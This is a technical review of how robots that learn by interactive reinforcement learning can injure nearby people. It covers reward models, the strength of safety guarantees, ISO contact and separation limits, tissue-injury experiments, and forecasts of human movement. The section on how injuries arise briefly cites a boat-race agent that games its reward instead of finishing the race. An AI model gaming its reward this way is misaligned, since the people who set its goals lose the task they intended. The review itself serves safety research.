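# Keeping people safe in interactive reinforcement learning

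## Interactive reinforcement learning and the ways it can injure people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. In interactive reinforcement learning, people rate the agent's behaviour, advise it, demonstrate the task, take over the controls or work beside it, while it learns and sometimes long afterwards. Much of this happens on a screen, where a bad action does little harm. But when the agent controls a robot, the people helping it learn are often within its reach, and the errors it makes during trial and error can injure them.

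For example, a robot arm might stand at an assembly bench and hand parts to a worker. Cameras track the part and the worker's hands. Ten times a second, a computer reads the sensors and sends the arm a command. The agent has to find a movement that puts the part in the worker's palm quickly and gently, because no engineer has written one out.

### Learning by trial and error

Engineers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, r, γ) in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025). S is the set of states. At the bench, a state consists of the arm's joint angles and speeds and the positions of the part and the worker's hands. A is the set of actions, here motor commands. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function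 r(s, a) gives a number, perhaps +1 when the part reaches the palm and −0.01 for each time step of a tenth of a second. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away is worth about 0.37 of an immediate one.

The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and in most current systems it is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the ways a run might unfold:

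J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In this description, the worker is only part of the environment. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Real people fit this assumption poorly, because the position of a hand does not show fatigue or an intention to grab a falling screw. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that person and robot also adapt to each other, so the environment changes while the agent is still learning it.

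At the start, the agent does not know which movements work, so it has to alternate between exploitation (repeating what has worked) and exploration (trying actions whose results are uncertain). Basic algorithms may need millions of samples, according to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. A simulator can supply them easily, but on a physical robot one million commands would take about 28 hours of continuous motion. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning for robots, large-scale random exploration in the physical world is generally impractical, partly because of wear, slow resets and danger.

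### What people contribute, and where they stand

Human help can cut the number of trials an agent needs to learn. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work such as Thomaz and Breazeal's in 2006, in which trainers gave an agent simple positive or negative feedback. Researchers have since added many other ways for people to help, each acting on a different part of the learning process.

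| Input | What the worker does at the bench | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a handover | The reward, often by adding a human score to the programmed one |
| Preference | Picks the better of two handovers | A learned model of the reward |
| Advice | Tells the arm to approach from the left | The policy, or the range of actions that the agent explores |
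| Demonstration | Guides the arm by hand through a good handover | The policy's starting point, or the agent's estimates of future reward |
| Takeover | Stops the arm or steers it with a joystick | The action itself, and often the training data |
| Shared control | Moves the arm jointly with the agent | The action, through an arbitration rule that combines the two commands |

All of these inputs are imperfect signals. Ratings always arrive after the event, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that a rating may refer to a single moment or to everything the agent has just done. The agent could therefore apply a thumbs-down for a sudden movement near the worker's face to the gentle release that came after it. Advice assumes that the person already knows a nearly optimal way to do the task.

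A person's risk of injury depends at least as much on where they stand as on what they contribute. A teacher may train the arm from a desk or from inside its working area. A supervisor watches the arm and can stop it. A partner has to be close to take the part out of the gripper. A bystander, such as a colleague who walks past the bench, contributes nothing and may not know that the arm is learning. One worker can be teacher, supervisor and partner in the same minute. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) saw both an opportunity and an obligation in this process, because the operator can steer the learning towards safe results but is also exposed to its hazards.

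### How injuries arise

Exploration is the most direct way that interactive reinforcement learning can injure people. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, observe that a robot without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. A robot arm may have to swing fast towards a person's wrist to learn that doing so is bad. Training in simulation first removes many crude errors, but every simulator leaves something out, and errors that depend on what is missing remain.

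A wrong reward can make even a fully trained agent dangerous. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi recount the case of an agent in a boat race that earned the highest reward by hitting special targets along the track, so it never headed for the finish. A robot arm rewarded only for parts per hour would favour the shortest path to the worker's palm, even one through the space where the worker's forearm rests. Asking people to supply the reward does not solve this problem. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) warn in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people find it hard to convey safety limits alongside performance when those limits are conditional or rarely apply.

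An experiment by Coroiu and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center shows how easily feedback can miss a safety concern. In virtual reality, 44 participants sorted the contents of crates that a humanoid robot brought and took away. Of these, 23 could open a feedback window whenever they liked to answer whether the robot had kept sufficient distance, while the other 21 were asked the same question after every third crate. The prompted group gave more answers (9.2 on average, against 5.2), and 93% of them were positive, against 78% in the other group. But the volunteered answers matched participants' later reports of how safe they felt far better than the prompted answers did. A robot trained on the prompted answers would probably have learned that its distances were fine. The result should be read with some caution because the prompts coincided with the completion of a task, an automatic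 stop at one metre kept the distance technically sufficient throughout, and no robot learned from the answers.

A policy with a sound reward can still fail in a situation unlike those it trained on. If the worker puts on bulky gloves, or a second person reaches across the bench, the network still produces a command, which may be a poor one. Sensor faults have a similar effect. When a crate blocks the camera, the state no longer includes the worker's hand, and the arm moves as though the space were free. Much of the theory doesn't address this problem. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, assume direct access to possibly noisy measurements of the robot's state, and Krasowski and colleagues assume that the system can observe the full state to within a known precision.

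People also make mistakes. A worker may praise a fast handover while looking elsewhere, or push the joystick the wrong way. Gu and colleagues criticize existing methods for often ignoring the possibility that people give wrong safety signals, by accident or, in the extreme case, on purpose. Retzlaff and colleagues add that people may need special training and an informative interface to intervene well.

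Finally, the policy can change after somebody has approved it. Eder and colleagues found that TS 15066, a then forthcoming international specification for collaborative robots, required the hardware, software, workspace and task to be final before the risk assessment. An arm that keeps learning does not fit that procedure, because the policy it runs a month later may not be the one that was assessed. Learning from a single safe demonstration raises the same difficulty. In a pendulum experiment that they cite, the robot's hand moved quite differently from the human demonstrator's because the two gripped the pendulum differently, so a safety assessment of the demonstration might not have held for the robot. It is also unclear whether the worker would notice if the policy got worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how users can judge whether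 their feedback improved the policy.

### What a guarantee can mean

Engineers use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. Brunke and colleagues rank safety constraints as hard, probabilistic or soft, and count limits on average cost as soft. For a person at the bench, a more useful ranking treats average cost separately and adds a category for test records, which are often the only evidence available. Suppose that a cost c equals 1 whenever the arm strikes the worker harder than an agreed limit, and 0 otherwise.

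A worst-case proof establishes that c = 0 at every step, for every movement of the worker and every disturbance that the model allows. In the usual construction, described by Krasowski and colleagues, the computer calculates all the states that could follow from a proposed action before the arm moves. It accepts the action only if each of those states is safe and leaves at least one further verified action. By induction, an arm that starts in a safe state with a verified action always has a safe way to continue. The proof applies only if the model covers everything the real system can do. If the model allows for hand speeds up to two metres per second and the worker lunges at three, the proof no longer applies. Researchers also often weaken the specification so that an unavoidable collision caused by somebody else does not count against the robot, which means the worker may be hurt even when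 the robot meets the specification.

A bound on probability allows the event but limits its chance, for example Pr(strike) ≤ δ. The period the bound covers matters a great deal. The definition that Brunke and colleagues give applies to each time step separately. If each step has a 99.9% probability of being safe and the steps are independent, then at ten steps a second the chance of at least one violation within a minute is about 45%. A bound on the whole run, such as the limit on eventual failure that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, is much more informative. Both kinds of bound depend on a probability model that engineers choose or estimate from data, and that model has to match what happens at the bench.

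A bound on average cost limits the expected total, E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d, where d is a budget. Constraints take this form in a constrained Markov decision process, a framework Eitan Altman set out in 1999. The guarantee applies to the mean over many runs, so with an undiscounted budget of 0.01 per handover and 500 handovers in a shift, the arm may strike the worker five times a shift on average and still comply. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on runtime enforcement, notes that constraints that hold in expectation do not rule out unsafe events.

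*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a constraint on average cost can imply a constraint on probability if the cost is chosen suitably, but the two are not equivalent. The expected number of strikes is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 also caps that probability at 0.01. Capping the probability does not cap the expected number in the same way, because one rare bad run may contain many strikes. With discounting, the budget no longer guarantees the cap on probability either. If γ = 0.99, a strike thirty seconds into a run counts as only 0.05, so a policy could strike the worker at that moment in one run out of five and still stay within a budget of 0.01.

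Test results need statistical analysis before they can put a bound on risk. After 1,000 handovers without a strike, the strike rate is below about 0.3% per handover with 95% confidence, assuming that the trials were independent, future handovers resemble them and the policy stays the same. At 500 handovers a shift, a rate of 0.3% would still mean an average of 1.5 strikes per shift. Simulated trials provide weaker evidence. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), a simulation study in which an installer could take over from the robot, limits its claims to the simulated tests and gives no formal safety guarantee for learning or for use on a real robot.

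These claims, from proof to test record, are ordered by logical strength, which may not match how well they protect people. Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions built into the problem. For the arm, these include that the cameras detect the hand, the hand moves no faster than the stated limit, the brakes work and the computer finishes its check in time. A proof that assumes the wrong speed limit for the hand may protect the worker less than a modest probability bound that accounts for realistic sensor errors.

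### How researchers have framed safety

Two bodies of research bear on the worker's safety, and for most of their history they have developed largely separately. One, safe reinforcement learning, has concentrated on constraints. An influential 2015 survey by García and Fernández divided its methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. Ten years later, Kushwaha and colleagues describe the constrained Markov decision process as the prevalent formalism, while external mechanisms usually enforce limits that must hold at every instant. One such mechanism is a safety filter, a runtime check that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft penalties during training and hard filters when the system runs. People rarely appear in this literature except as moving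 obstacles.

People are central to the literature on interactive reinforcement learning, but injury is a minor theme. The survey by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi covers work from 2010 to 2019, much of it on grid worlds and video games, and focuses mainly on faster learning and personalised behaviour. Retzlaff and colleagues divide human involvement into four phases (development, learning, evaluation and deployment) and concentrate on how to explain an agent's decisions in each.

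Gu and colleagues propose a three-stage framework meant to bring the two together. In safe exploration, the robot gathers information about its surroundings without harming anyone. In safety value alignment, it learns what the people around it intend and regard as acceptable. In safe collaboration, it works with them towards a shared goal. Information should flow in both directions throughout. The arm would ask the worker when it is uncertain and show what it is about to do, and the worker would question it as well as correct it. They expect this to reduce the labour of constant human supervision, which they consider prohibitive in complex applications. They list four open challenges: robustness to mistaken or malicious people, efficient use of scarce human data, transparency, and adaptation to environments that are unstable, uncertain or unknown.

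The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiment that tests it. The order of the stages is also questionable, because an arm that explores before it has learned what people regard as harmful needs a definition of harm from another source. In practice, engineers have to set limits in advance.

In the review half of their October 2026 paper, Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to a learning robot and the researchers measured how the people and the robot affected each other. The search covered one database, so it may have missed relevant work. Ten studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies' participants did not represent the intended users. Most of the 20 studies measured the robot's performance or people's satisfaction with it. Four looked at robot actions that affect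 safety, such as collisions, and one measured whether people felt safe.

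## Physical limits that define safe contact between people and robots

A controller cannot check an instruction such as "do not hurt anyone", so engineers translate it into limits on distance, speed, force and energy, mainly in two ways. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot stays far enough from people, or moves slowly enough, to stop before it can touch them. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the contact force, pressure or energy must stay below limits for pain and injury. Neither method depends on how the robot chooses its movements, so engineers can apply both to a robot arm that is still learning.

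### What the standards cover

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with a gripper, a program and parts to handle. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both parts in February 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2011 edition of Part 2, the part for integrators, listed four ways for people and robots to work together but gave no details of how to implement them. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied those details in 2016 with distance formulas and contact limits.

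The 2025 edition of Part 2 includes most of that specification. Hartmann and colleagues found that the formula for separation distance is now in a binding annex. The contact limits for 29 regions of the body kept their 2016 values and are in an annex that is formally for information only, although the binding text refers to it. Integrators who rely on power and force limiting must now measure contact forces and pressures, and assess contact with the head and face separately. The new edition also sets minimum reliability levels for safety functions, because a speed limit doesn't protect people if the device that monitors it fails.

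In Part 2, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" and stresses that only a complete application can count as collaborative. At an assembly bench, for example, a robot arm may have smooth, rounded surfaces, but if it is carrying sheet metal, the worker's hand may meet the edge of the sheet.

In the introduction to Part 1, ISO (2025) limits the series to workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults. Part 2 does not apply to healthcare, consumer products or service robots that the public can approach. A household robot that learns from its owner therefore falls outside the standard, though its designers could use the same calculations.

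### Stopping before contact

The protective separation distance, S_p, is the smallest permissible gap between a hazardous moving part of the robot and a person. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a paper on combining the two methods, gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then decelerates at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 seconds.

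| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it, plus the errors in the person's and the robot's measured positions | Assumed | 0.20 m |
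| S_p | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.09 m |

The person's movement accounts for nearly 60% of the total. Engineers use 1.6 m/s as a default walking speed when the system does not measure the person's speed. This distance grows quickly when the robot takes longer to stop. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* took 0.43 seconds to stop after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, so the person's movement alone required 0.85 m.

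Robots that stop very fast can work much closer to people, but published figures need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, describes a robot that moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. It gives a separation distance of 0.236 m, excluding the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. That is probably too low, because it includes a braking distance of only 0.05 m. At constant deceleration, the robot would need 0.25 m to stop from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m.

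A controller usually needs the calculation in reverse, because it knows the current distance S and has to find the highest safe speed. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the formula for the robot's speed, with v_h for the person's speed, T_r for the reaction time, a for the robot's deceleration and C for all the margins together:

v_max = √( v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − C) ) − a·T_r − v_h

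The arm in the example decelerates at about 3.3 m/s². It may move at 1 m/s when it is 1.09 m from the worker, and at about 0.38 m/s when it is 0.6 m away. At 0.36 m it must stop, because the worker could cover 0.16 m during the reaction time and the margins add the other 0.2 m. Under these assumptions, the arm can never put a part into the worker's palm. It could put the part down and retreat, but a direct handover needs rules that allow contact.

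The simple version of the formula also assumes that the robot moves at a constant speed during the reaction time and then slows at a constant rate, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) makes explicit. An arm that is still speeding up when the stop command arrives will travel further than the formula predicts. Engineers can allow for this by using the highest speed the arm could reach during the reaction time.

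### Limiting the energy of contact

How much a contact hurts depends partly on whether the body part can move away and how long the contact lasts. In a free contact, the hand recoils, while in a clamped contact, the robot arm traps the hand against the bench or between two of the arm's segments. The force peaks during the first half second, called the transient phase. If the contact lasts longer, it enters the quasi-static phase, in which the robot keeps pressing. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) treats the quasi-static phase as negligible for free contacts.

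Many robots stop when they detect a collision, but stopping mainly relieves the sustained pressure. Thumm and colleagues point out that robots react too slowly to reduce the first peak of the impact by much. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

To find that speed, engineers model the body part as a spring with stiffness k. Pressing it with force F stores an energy of F²/2k, so a limit on force can become a limit on energy. In a collision between an arm of mass m_r and a body part of mass m_h, the energy available to compress the spring is ½μv², where v is the speed at which the two approach each other and μ = m_r·m_h / (m_r + m_h). The speed limit is then

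v_max = √(2T/μ)

where T is the permitted energy. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes this kind of conversion, which needs the maximum force and the stiffness for each region of the body. A clamped hand cannot recoil, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite. In that case μ equals the robot's mass m, and the limit becomes v = √(2T/m).

The mass in this formula is the reflected mass, which is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact in the direction of movement. It depends on the arm's posture. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024) found a posture that reduced it to 1.50 kg for a robot holding a screwdriver. The standard's simpler method uses half the robot's total mass. Thumm and colleagues reject this method as incorrect, citing earlier research.

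Thumm and colleagues needed energy limits for the SARA shield, a safety filter that slows a robot when contact is possible. They took the limits for blunt contact from the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2 and most of the limits for sharp contact from experiments on animal tissue. The wedge is a 90-degree prism, the edge is the corner of a tetrahedron, and the sheet is 1.5 mm thick. All values are in joules.

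| Tool shape and type of contact | Hand | Lower arm | Upper arm | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, clamped or free | 0.49 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Wedge, clamped | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wedge, free | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Edge, clamped | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Edge, free | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Sheet, clamped | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
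| Sheet, free | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

In one experiment, their robot had a reflected mass of 4.26 kg at the contact point. If a robot with that mass clamps a worker's hand with a blunt surface, the speed limit is √(2 × 0.49 / 4.26), or about 0.48 m/s. With an edge, it falls to √(2 × 0.02 / 4.26), or about 0.10 m/s, so the shape of the tool changes the permitted speed almost fivefold. A free hand can take a faster impact because it recoils. ISO gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so in the two-mass model a blunt impact could reach about 1.4 m/s before the hand absorbed 0.49 J. The SARA shield does not allow this higher speed for blunt contacts, because it compares the robot's whole kinetic energy with the limit.

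In the table, the limit for a free hand is about four times as high for a wedge (2.0 J) as for a blunt surface (0.49 J) because the two limits are based on different kinds of harm. The blunt limits are based on the onset of pain, while the limits for free contact with sharp objects (except at the face) are based on visible damage to dead tissue. A worker hit by a wedge at 2.0 J might therefore be in considerable pain even if the skin is unbroken.

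### The experiments behind the limits

ISO's force and pressure limits are based on tests of when people start to feel pain from blunt objects. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues list nine sets of data on when pain starts in the hand or forearm, including the one in ISO/TS 15066. Seven come from living volunteers. None used a sharp edge, although some used small contact surfaces with rounded edges. Thumm and colleagues say such studies seem to confirm ISO's limits for clamped, blunt contact, but note that the studies' results vary widely.

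Researchers cannot cut volunteers to find out when skin breaks, so they use animal tissue. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues dropped weights fitted with a wedge, an edge or a sheet onto pig dew claws (351 drops) and chicken drumsticks (117 drops), each resting on a firm support to imitate clamping. Impact speeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 m/s. They then examined the skin and dissected the tissue to look for damage to muscle and bone.

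The edge cut the pig skin at 496 ± 391 newtons and left only an imprint at 197 ± 192 newtons. These ranges overlap so much that force alone predicts cuts poorly. The same edge cut the chicken skin at just 78 ± 18 newtons. Human skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 mm thick, which is thicker than chicken skin and within the range for pigs, but heat during slaughter toughens pig skin. The results for bone were more reassuring. The sheet damaged pig bone at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons, and an earlier study of fingers from human cadavers found that most fractures began between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons, with outliers as low as 291.

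The researchers tested each combination of conditions only three times, so they drew no statistical conclusions. Dead tissue also cannot reliably show whether a living hand would have bruised.

In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) built two pendulums to test free contact. One carried a pig's foot or dew claw and could swing back on impact. Its effective mass was either 2.6 or 6.4 kg, to represent the hand and different lengths of arm. The other carried the tool and represented a robot of about 3 to 9 kg. Of 714 valid collisions, 333 cut the skin and 19 injured tendon or bone.

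The edge cut the skin much less often at lower speeds. Across all tests at up to 2 m/s, it cut the skin in 54% of collisions with the lighter pendulum and 63% with the heavier one. Below 1 m/s, it did so in 25% and 32%. Below 0.5 m/s, it cut the skin in none of the collisions with the lighter pendulum and 17% of those with the heavier one, while the wedge and the sheet caused no cuts. These low-speed results are the least precise. At the slowest setting, nominally 0.25 m/s, the tool struck at 0.34 ± 0.10 m/s.

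Comparing the two experiments, Thumm and colleagues write that critical skin injuries occur at speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamped contact. Their energy limits for the hand are more cautious, allowing speeds only about three to six times higher in free contact at equal robot mass. They also apply the pig results to the chest and upper arm, assuming that human skin there resembles dew claw skin. Neither experiment tested this assumption.

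### Whether 0.25 m/s is slow enough

Integrators can also use a reduced-speed function, which caps the robot at 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues interpret the 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2 to mean that any contact below this speed is safe. They object that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at 0.25 m/s, and that even a light one can injure people if it has a sharp tool.

The energy limits support them. At 0.25 m/s, a reflected mass of 4.26 kg carries about 0.13 J. That is slightly above the blunt limit for the face, above all three sharp limits, and more than six times the limit for an edge. It is well below the blunt limit for a clamped hand, which the robot would need a reflected mass of about 16 kg to exceed at this speed.

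Other requirements in the 2025 edition answer part of the criticism. Hartmann and colleagues report that, for power and force limiting, Part 2 calls for measures such as rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings, in addition to the force and pressure measurements. An integrator who followed all these requirements would probably find that a bare blade at 0.25 m/s was unacceptable, but would not learn this from the speed cap alone.

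But some tasks need a sharp tool. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues tested whether a robot could handle a screwdriver and a thin circuit board safely by using a posture with a low reflected mass and moving at 0.1 or 0.2 m/s. In 29 collisions with pig claws held against a wall, the robot left 21 imprints but caused no cuts or damage to muscle or bone. This is encouraging, but the robot followed a fixed path in a known posture. A learning agent may approach the same spot in a posture that makes the arm effectively much heavier.

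Learning also makes physical measurements harder to rely on. The integrator measures contact at selected points and speeds, and Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues note that every change to the application can require new measurements and a halt in production. An arm whose policy changes daily would constantly need new measurements. An energy limit is more practical, because the controller can calculate the arm's reflected mass and speed for any movement, even one nobody has measured. The controller still needs information about the tool's shape and whether a hand could get trapped.

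### What the limits leave out

Contact limits restrict the robot's movement but do little about the person's. Thumm and colleagues assume, as most similar methods do, that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg that swings at 1.6 m/s has about 0.77 J of kinetic energy, which is more than the blunt-contact limit for a hand. A worker could therefore exceed the limit by hitting a stationary robot arm. A safety filter cannot prevent this, though padding and a sensible layout can make it less harmful.

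The limits may also fail to protect people with frailer bodies, such as children or elderly patients, because the standard covers working adults. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues argue that a proper injury database would have to account for medical factors such as age, and they call for research institutes around the world to build one together. Until such data exist, a designer of a care robot would have to choose lower limits without knowing how much lower they should be.

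People can also get hurt without any contact. If the arm suddenly swings towards a worker, the worker may jump back and trip over a crate, even if the arm stops in time to satisfy the separation formula. Robots that walk or drive create further hazards, including falling on somebody. Part 2 doesn't cover the hazards of a robot arm moving around on a mobile platform. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, describes research on control systems that cope with hardware failures and falls, but finds that work on the main safety standards lags behind the technology.

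The formulas do not account for fear and stress either. Sárosi treats perceived safety, or how safe people feel, as part of safety, and finds that researchers study such social and ethical questions less often than physical protection. Researchers usually measure perceived safety with a questionnaire after the task or short questions during it. Some also record signs of stress such as heart rate or sweating, but these can rise because the task is difficult or physically tiring, so they are hard to interpret without the person's own account.

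People may report in questionnaires that they feel unsafe near a robot that meets the physical limits. In the German Aerospace Center's virtual-reality experiment, 22% of the answers that participants volunteered about the robot's distance were not positive, although the distance was always technically sufficient. A team that wants the worker at the bench to feel safe would have to measure that feeling separately, and probably keep the arm slower or further away than the injury limits require.

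## Predicting where a person may move

A robot arm that needs 0.4 seconds to stop has to start braking before the worker's hand arrives, so its controller needs a forecast of where the hand could be 0.4 seconds from now. Every guarantee about a robot near people depends on such a forecast. Even the separation formula relies on one, since it assumes that the worker approaches no faster than a stated speed. Engineers can measure the robot's motors and brakes, but they have no equation for how the person moves. Pereira and Althoff point out in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* that this makes the space a person might occupy grow very fast.

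A model that allows almost any movement the body can make leaves the robot little room to work. Excluding some movements gives the robot more room, but the model's guarantee fails if the person makes one of them.

### Every movement the body allows

The most cautious approach calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the person could be in at time t:

R(t) = { χ(t; x₀, u) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u(τ) ∈ U for all τ ≤ t }

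X₀ contains the states that the latest measurement allows, U contains all the ways the person might move, and χ is the resulting state. As Thumm and colleagues note, nobody can compute the exact set of reachable states in general, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to include every position the person could reach. The robot may sometimes stop unnecessarily because of the extra space.

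Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, describe an open-source tool that does this for the whole body. It models limbs as capsules (cylinders with a half-sphere at each end) and the hands, feet and head as balls. If the sensors place a hand at y(0) with an error of at most δ, and the hand moves no faster than v, then after t seconds it must be inside a ball around y(0) whose radius is

r(t) = r_hand + δ + v·t

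For a forearm, the software expands the range of possible elbow and wrist positions in the same way and encloses both in one capsule. The tool sets r_hand to 0.205 m and δ to 4 mm.

| Time ahead | Growth at 1.6 m/s | Radius of the hand's ball | Volume of the ball | Growth at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0.21 m | 0.04 m³ | 0 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.16 m | 0.37 m | 0.21 m³ | 0.20 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.69 m | 1.4 m³ | 0.60 m |
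| 1 s | 1.60 m | 1.81 m | 25 m³ | 2.00 m |

After one second, the ball for a single hand has the volume of a small room, so worst-case prediction is practical only for robots that stop quickly. In the tests by Schepp and colleagues, the robot took 0.19 seconds to brake on average and never more than 0.53 seconds.

The tool also calculates a set from limits on acceleration and another from the length of an outstretched arm. Each of the three sets contains every position the person could reach, so the robot's movement is safe if it avoids at least one of them. The acceleration limit helps only briefly, because at the tool's limit of 50 m/s², a hand starting at rest could move 25t² metres in t seconds, which is less than 2t metres only for the first 0.08 seconds. Calculating all three sets and checking them against the robot took less than 100 microseconds. In trials that included punches and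 a headbutt aimed at the robot, the sets contained every measured position and the robot stopped before each potential collision.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed, and the same research group in Munich has used two values. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, assumed that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. Two years later, Thumm and colleagues assumed 1.6 m/s for every part of the body. Both papers cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety devices around machines. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855 uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At an assembly bench, the hands are usually closest to the robot, so 2 m/s seems the better choice. If the robot takes 0.4 seconds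 to stop, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 16 cm farther in that time than one moving at 1.6 m/s.

A person can move faster than either figure. ISO (2010) left out running, jumping and falling, as does the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), so the model doesn't cover a worker who trips and falls towards the arm. The 2024 edition adds that other kinds of approach can be faster than its values, and it covers only people aged 14 and over.

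Suppose the worker lunges at 3 m/s towards the arm from the separation-distance example, which moves at 1 m/s and takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake. A controller that assumes the worker moves at 1.6 m/s starts the stop when the gap is 0.89 m, leaving aside margins for measurement error. The worker reaches the arm 0.23 seconds later, when the arm is still moving at about 0.57 m/s. The controller detects the lunge because it measures the hand's position every few milliseconds, but it cannot make the arm brake faster. A robot that is allowed to touch people at low speed has a similar problem, because its controller may not slow it down until the person is too close.

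The sensors also have to detect the person. Schepp and colleagues describe vehicle research that assumes somebody could emerge from hidden areas at maximum speed. If a crate blocked the camera at the bench, the same rule would treat the space behind it as if a hand were already there.

### A person who brakes when necessary

Two people who meet in a corridor each expect the other to slow down if a collision is close, so neither plans for the other's worst possible movement. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) turns this expectation into a formal assumption. The person may do anything while they can still guarantee their own safety. Once they can't, they take some action from a backup set, such as braking at a certain rate or harder while steering within a certain angle. The person also expects that the robot might take its own backup action, such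 as gradual braking.

Let x′ be the state just after the robot's proposed action. The robot may take the action only if x′ is recoverable, which means that for every sequence of human backup actions, with the robot repeating its own backup action,

- xₜ is safe for every step t = 0, …, k, and
- at step k, both have come to rest in a safe position.

For example, a mobile robot might have to cross an aisle while a worker pushes a cart towards the crossing at 1.5 m/s. If engineers assume the worker will brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, they can expect the cart to stop within 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2.25 m. The robot may enter when the cart is 3 m away, because the worker could stop in time even if the robot halted halfway across. When the cart is 2 m away, the robot has to wait. Under a worst-case model, the worker might not brake at all.

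This calculation assumes the worker brakes at once. If they take half a second to notice the robot, the cart travels another 0.75 m, so it needs the full 3 m to stop. Engineers can allow for the delay by assuming gentler braking, but the robot then waits more often.

Inala and colleagues tested the method on simulated merging, crossing and turning manoeuvres. They added the check to an aggressive controller that ignored people, and compared it with a planner that predicted people's movements from their current speed. Over 100 simulations with simulated people, the checked controller caused no collisions and reached its goal much sooner than the planner, which had some collisions. But the team had chosen the most aggressive settings that still kept the simulated people safe, so the lack of collisions is partly a result of tuning.

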